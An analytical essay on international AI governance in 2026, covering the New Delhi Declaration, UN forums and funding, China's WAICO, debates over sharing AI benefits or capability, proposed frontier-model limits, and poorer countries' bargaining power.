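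The New Delhi Declaration "takes note of" the charter, wording that diplomats choose carefully. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval in its own resolutions. A government that endorsed the declaration has therefore done little more than acknowledge that the charter exists.

The New Delhi declaration contains no sum of money, no deadline and no duty that a country could fail to perform. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The text contains nothing about chips, competition or the concentration of AI in a few companies or states. The joint statement from the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025, went slightly further and listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign that statement, for stated reasons other than market concentration, but both endorsed the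 New Delhi declaration. China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also endorsed it, and they are unlikely to have all agreed to a more demanding text.

Reports differ on how many endorsed it because they count different things at different times:

- The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) gives 86 countries.
- The Week gives 88 countries and organisations. The difference of two is probably the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, both of which were on the list.
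- Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) has 88 countries in the headline but 88 countries and international organisations in the article.
- The foreign ministry's final list has 92 names, made up of 90 countries and the same two organisations, so about four countries must have joined late.

Only 12 of the 90 countries are African, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa is among them.

AI companies made two further voluntary promises at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They promised to share anonymised findings on how people use AI, and to test models better in more languages and settings. The testing would help a clinic more than anything in the declaration if the companies published their results for each language.

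The list of endorsers has grown since February, but the declaration set no date for a progress report, so nobody has to account for what the charter or the commons has achieved. A stronger promise might specify who owes what to whom, from when, and who checks. For example, every country with a frontier developer could promise to reserve 1% of its new AI computing for public bodies in low-income countries, at cost, from January 2028, with the UN publishing the hours delivered each year. Several signatories would not have signed a declaration that included this promise.

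### The United Nations forum, panel and proposed fund

The UN has the widest membership of any body that discusses AI. In 2025, its General Assembly passed a resolution establishing the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which grew out of the Global Digital Compact that member states adopted in 2024. The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a platform for all governments and other interested groups to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

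Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At least 73 of those countries had not endorsed India's New Delhi Declaration. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the meeting as a rare opportunity when other routes for international cooperation are closing.

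The Dialogue can't pass rules or fund projects. It ended with a summary by its two chairs, who observed four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them. One is that countries need to build capacity as well as gain access. Another is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop and govern AI, which makes "sustained investment" essential. These points come closer to the problem of concentration than anything in the New Delhi text. But the summary only records what the chairs heard, and it doesn't bind any government. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

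The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on what is known about AI. The report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces a programme that scheduled the panel's first annual report for the opening morning in Geneva. The panel could be useful to a country with no AI laboratory of its own, because its assessment doesn't come from a supplier. But it has no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

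International efforts to widen access to AI lack money. In 2024, an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI. At the New Delhi summit, Guterres called for $3 billion in voluntary contributions to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion in 2026, or about $3 billion every day and a half.

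The sum looks better compared with a small ministry's needs. Split equally among 75 poorer countries, $3 billion would give each $40 million. That would pay for two engineers, shared safety tests and collections of local speech for decades, or for about two training runs the size of Switzerland's Apertus. The fund could therefore do a lot for adaptation but would not help a country catch up with the leading developers. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money.

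### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up a permanent, treaty-based body called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

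WAICO is open to any state. Its Council of members makes the decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. WAICO's first task is capacity building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that want AI with those that supply it, and support the UN's work.

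By August it had 37 members, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Senegal and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any EU country. The members have roughly 40% of the world's population, less than the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC cites. More than two-fifths of the people in member countries live in China.

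The National People's Congress Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 6 November (Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). The organisation had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to ratify. Preparations for full operation continue (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). The organisation has a headquarters and a list of members, but it is too new to have trained anyone or settled a dispute.

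President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight a year for each of about 130 developing countries. Eight well-chosen engineers could make a real difference to a small health ministry, although they would presumably learn on Chinese models and cloud services.

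Supporters and critics disagree about whether WAICO complements the UN or competes with it. China Economic Review calls it a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. Guterres, who attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). SESEC leaves open whether members will have real influence or end up adopting Chinese-led standards. That will depend largely on the Council's voting rules and on who pays for the Secretariat.

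India has not joined WAICO. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules because many of its BRICS partners have joined. Just over half of WAICO's members, 19 of the 37 on SESEC's list, also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so they have not committed to WAICO alone.

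| | Who belongs | What it can do | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, with its charter and commons | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Encourage voluntary projects | None promised | Adopted, with no date for a review |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members; 163 sent delegations | Discuss and publish a summary | None for projects | Next meeting in May 2027 |
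| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish a yearly assessment | None for projects | At work since early 2026 |
| Proposed UN fund | Open to voluntary donors | Pay for skills, data and computing | Target of $3 billion | A proposal |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Train, match suppliers with buyers, adopt Council decisions | No budget announced at the launch | Ratified by China first, still being set up |

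### Share the benefits, or spread the ability to build?

Diplomatic texts can call for both wider access and greater safety because they rarely specify which AI systems they cover. The two aims hardly conflict for the AI tools clinics use today, but they may for the most capable systems. People who have thought hard about this disagree over whether poorer countries should receive the benefits of those systems or gain the ability to build them.

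One side would leave the most capable systems with a few well-guarded holders and share what those systems produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the underlying worry that some future technology may let a small group cause mass destruction so easily that ordinary policing can't prevent it. If an AI model gave people that ability, releasing its weights would be an irreversible mistake. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang therefore argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they do with nuclear weapons materials.

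This argument also requires that the few holders protect their systems from theft, don't abuse them, and share the benefits. Several of its supporters have proposed ways to share them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a coalition of democracies that gains a clear lead in AI and offers the benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes a similar bargain, in which countries that accept common safety rules share in the gains. The windfall clause mentioned at the start would share profits instead.

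The promise to share is the weakest premise. While several countries could still build a dangerous system, the leaders in AI have a reason to share in exchange for an agreement not to build one. They lose that reason once those countries have fallen too far behind to try. Similar promises have a mixed record even when nobody stood to lose much power. Rich countries accepted a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid in 1970, and on average they have never given much more than half of that. COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

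A promise of supply is easier to rely on when the supplier no longer controls the goods. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, paid for with about $150 million in voluntary contributions, from which a country can buy fuel if its normal supply fails. An AI equivalent might hold tested copies of capable models, and enough chips in several countries to run them for essential services. Models go out of date much faster than uranium, but clinics could use a model for years after it stopped being the best. However, those who now hold the models would have to trust the store's guards, so the store is least likely to contain the systems that they and the countries seeking access really disagree about.

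Others want more countries and companies to be able to build advanced AI themselves. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect governments and companies to neglect people once AI does their work, just as governments that live on oil money often neglect citizens whose work and taxes they don't need. If they are right, a country that only receives AI's benefits is in a weak position, because it has nothing to withhold if those benefits shrink. Norway, the usual counterexample, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. No such institutions exist between countries, so a patient in Kenya who depends on AI from California has no vote there.

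The second reason for spreading the ability is defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the programmer Vitalik Buterin favours technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to keep AI from spreading are hard to enforce and leave society with single points of failure. They argue that governments should make societies more resilient instead.

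The premise that many defenders can outmatch a few attackers is doubtful, though it may hold in some fields but not others. If N holders each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses invented numbers to show how much that chance depends on p.

| Who holds the system | Chance per holder per year | Chance of at least one disaster a year |
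|---|---|---|
| Five companies or governments | 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| A million people, with no special defences | 1 in a million | 63% |
| A million people, with defences that stop 99% of attempts | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Almost everyone in the second row is harmless, but the result is still terrible. With better defences, the wide distribution is safer than having five holders who might abuse their position or let the weights be stolen. But nobody knows the real figures, and the types of disaster differ. Software companies can often fix a flaw worldwide within days of learning about it, while nobody can vaccinate a population against a new virus that quickly. Defences are also weakest in the countries that the spread of AI is supposed to help, where a hospital may run for years on software that its maker no longer updates.

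Helen Toner of Georgetown University has suggested a compromise based on the fact that an ability usually becomes cheap within a few years of a laboratory showing it is possible. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and would use it to strengthen defences before the ability is widespread. For cyberattacks, the buffer between closed and open models is only about half a year. The compromise would attract poorer countries only if somebody paid for their defences during that time, and none of the texts signed in 2026 includes money for this.

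### What limits on frontier models would do to everyone else

The same dispute underlies proposals that the heads of the leading AI companies made in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

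On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under their proposal, a company would have to prove its safeguards adequate before passing each limit. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure means better prediction. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it.

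David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. If assessments, testing and resident evaluators cost a developer $200 million a year, OpenAI would pay about 0.4% of its annualised revenue, while a newcomer with revenue of $500 million would pay 40%. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by funding the evaluators through a levy on revenue, or by applying the rules only to models above a high threshold.

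The waiting period would have the opposite effect. The best open models are four months behind the best closed ones, and competitors working at full speed could close half to three-quarters of that gap if a leader stood still for 60 to 90 days. In practice they would gain less, because the leader could continue other work and competitors often learn by copying the leader. Still, a company that wanted only to protect its lead would not choose this rule.

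A limit on ability would also let slower companies catch up, since the leaders would have to stop at the limit until they had satisfied the conditions. Several companies would then sell models of about the same quality, which should push prices down. The leaders would keep their users, cloud contracts and stock of chips, so competition would be stronger in models than in the rest of the stack. But if the limit didn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, a leader could sell everyone else a limited model and keep a better one for its own research.

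Open-weight developers would find a safety condition hardest to meet, because they can't rely on filters and monitoring once a model is released. Open release might become impossible above some level of capability, and ministries that run their own models would then stop receiving better ones. A clinic could manage with its existing model for a long time, but a country that wanted to develop its own models from open ones could not.

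Neither plan gives importing countries a say. If Congress passed a law like Amodei's, American officials would decide which training runs to block, and governments elsewhere, such as Ghana's, would learn of the decisions only afterwards. Altman and Brockman's limits would begin as an agreement between companies. Competition authorities would have reason to examine it, because competitors who agree to restrict the quality of their products usually break the law unless they get an exemption. Authorities in Brazil, India or South Africa could attach conditions to an exemption, such as requiring the companies to keep models below the limit on sale in their countries and to publish their safety tests. The UN's scientific panel could also advise on where to set a limit, but its advice would not be binding.

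Slower AI development might delay new medicines for countries that import AI, but it would also give their hospitals more time to improve security before attackers get stronger tools. Taking part in the discussion would let these countries argue over that trade-off themselves.

### Bargaining power: market, minerals, data and coalitions

More than 80% of the world's people live in developing countries, and suppliers want them as customers. Clinics give a government little bargaining power because the fees they pay are so small. Consumers give it more, since the 20 million subscribers in the earlier example would pay the equivalent of 2.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. A government can use this bargaining power by letting suppliers sell to consumers only if they offer fair terms to public services.

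The threat to shut a company out is most credible where its competitors can serve the same people. A country could exclude one supplier with little harm to its citizens, but excluding all of them would hurt the country far more than the companies. *AI's Political Impact* notes that because switching is expensive, a company may also influence a government simply by being able to leave if it dislikes the rules. Companies also pressure governments directly, and the chapter cites an investigation, led by a Latin American centre for journalism, that documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions in several economies between 2012 and 2025.

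Several developing countries have deposits of minerals that AI hardware needs, but the World Bank doubts that these give them much leverage, because companies can't always extract known reserves at a profit and a country that mines ore usually has to sell it to whoever can process it. China's power over rare earths comes mainly from refining them. Indonesia has shown that a large producer can sometimes move into processing. It banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 and attracted a large smelting industry, but Chinese companies built and own much of it. A government that tried the same with a mineral available elsewhere would mostly lose customers.

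The World Bank is also sceptical about data. Developing countries generate a lot of it, but it is scattered across government agencies and informal systems, and divided among dozens or hundreds of languages, many with too few speakers to justify a specialised model. Buyers can also often collect their own data. If recording speech costs $10 an hour, as the preliminary figure from Malawi suggests, a government can't charge much more than that for recordings it already has. Once a company has a copy, the government can no longer withhold the data.

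Virus samples are an exception. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to buy. Four years later, WHO members adopted a framework under which manufacturers sign contracts to set aside part of their vaccine production in a pandemic. Indonesia succeeded because researchers needed current samples from infected people there and could not make a substitute. A serious drawback was that it had to withhold material the rest of the world needed for its safety. Few datasets are that hard to replace, although records of patients with a rare disease or data from a long-running local study might be.

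That leaves coalitions, which the World Bank recommends. The best model may be the Pan American Health Organization's Revolving Fund, through which countries in the Americas have bought vaccines together since 1979. Members pay the same price for a given vaccine whatever their size, and the organisation has long insisted on the lowest price its suppliers offer anyone. Health ministries could buy AI services in the same way. Since the fees are small and falling, instead of seeking a further discount the ministries would do better to bargain for notice before a model is withdrawn, the right to publish evaluations, and a copy of the weights in escrow.

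A coalition of this kind can break up if a supplier or its government offers one member a better deal. Members also have ties to different major powers. *AI's Political Impact* cites the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on genetically modified organisms, which countries with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify early, while those closer to the United States ratified late or never. Latin American countries send a disproportionate share of their exports to the United States, whereas East Asia's developing countries sell about as much to China. A coalition spanning both regions would find it hard to refuse an offer from either power.

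The 2026 agreements are poorly suited to collective bargaining because the sellers belong to them. China hosts WAICO and is likely to supply much of what its members buy, and the American-led Pax Silica has the same problem. Regional blocs such as the African Union and the Caribbean Community contain no frontier developer, so their members could agree on common terms before negotiating with one.
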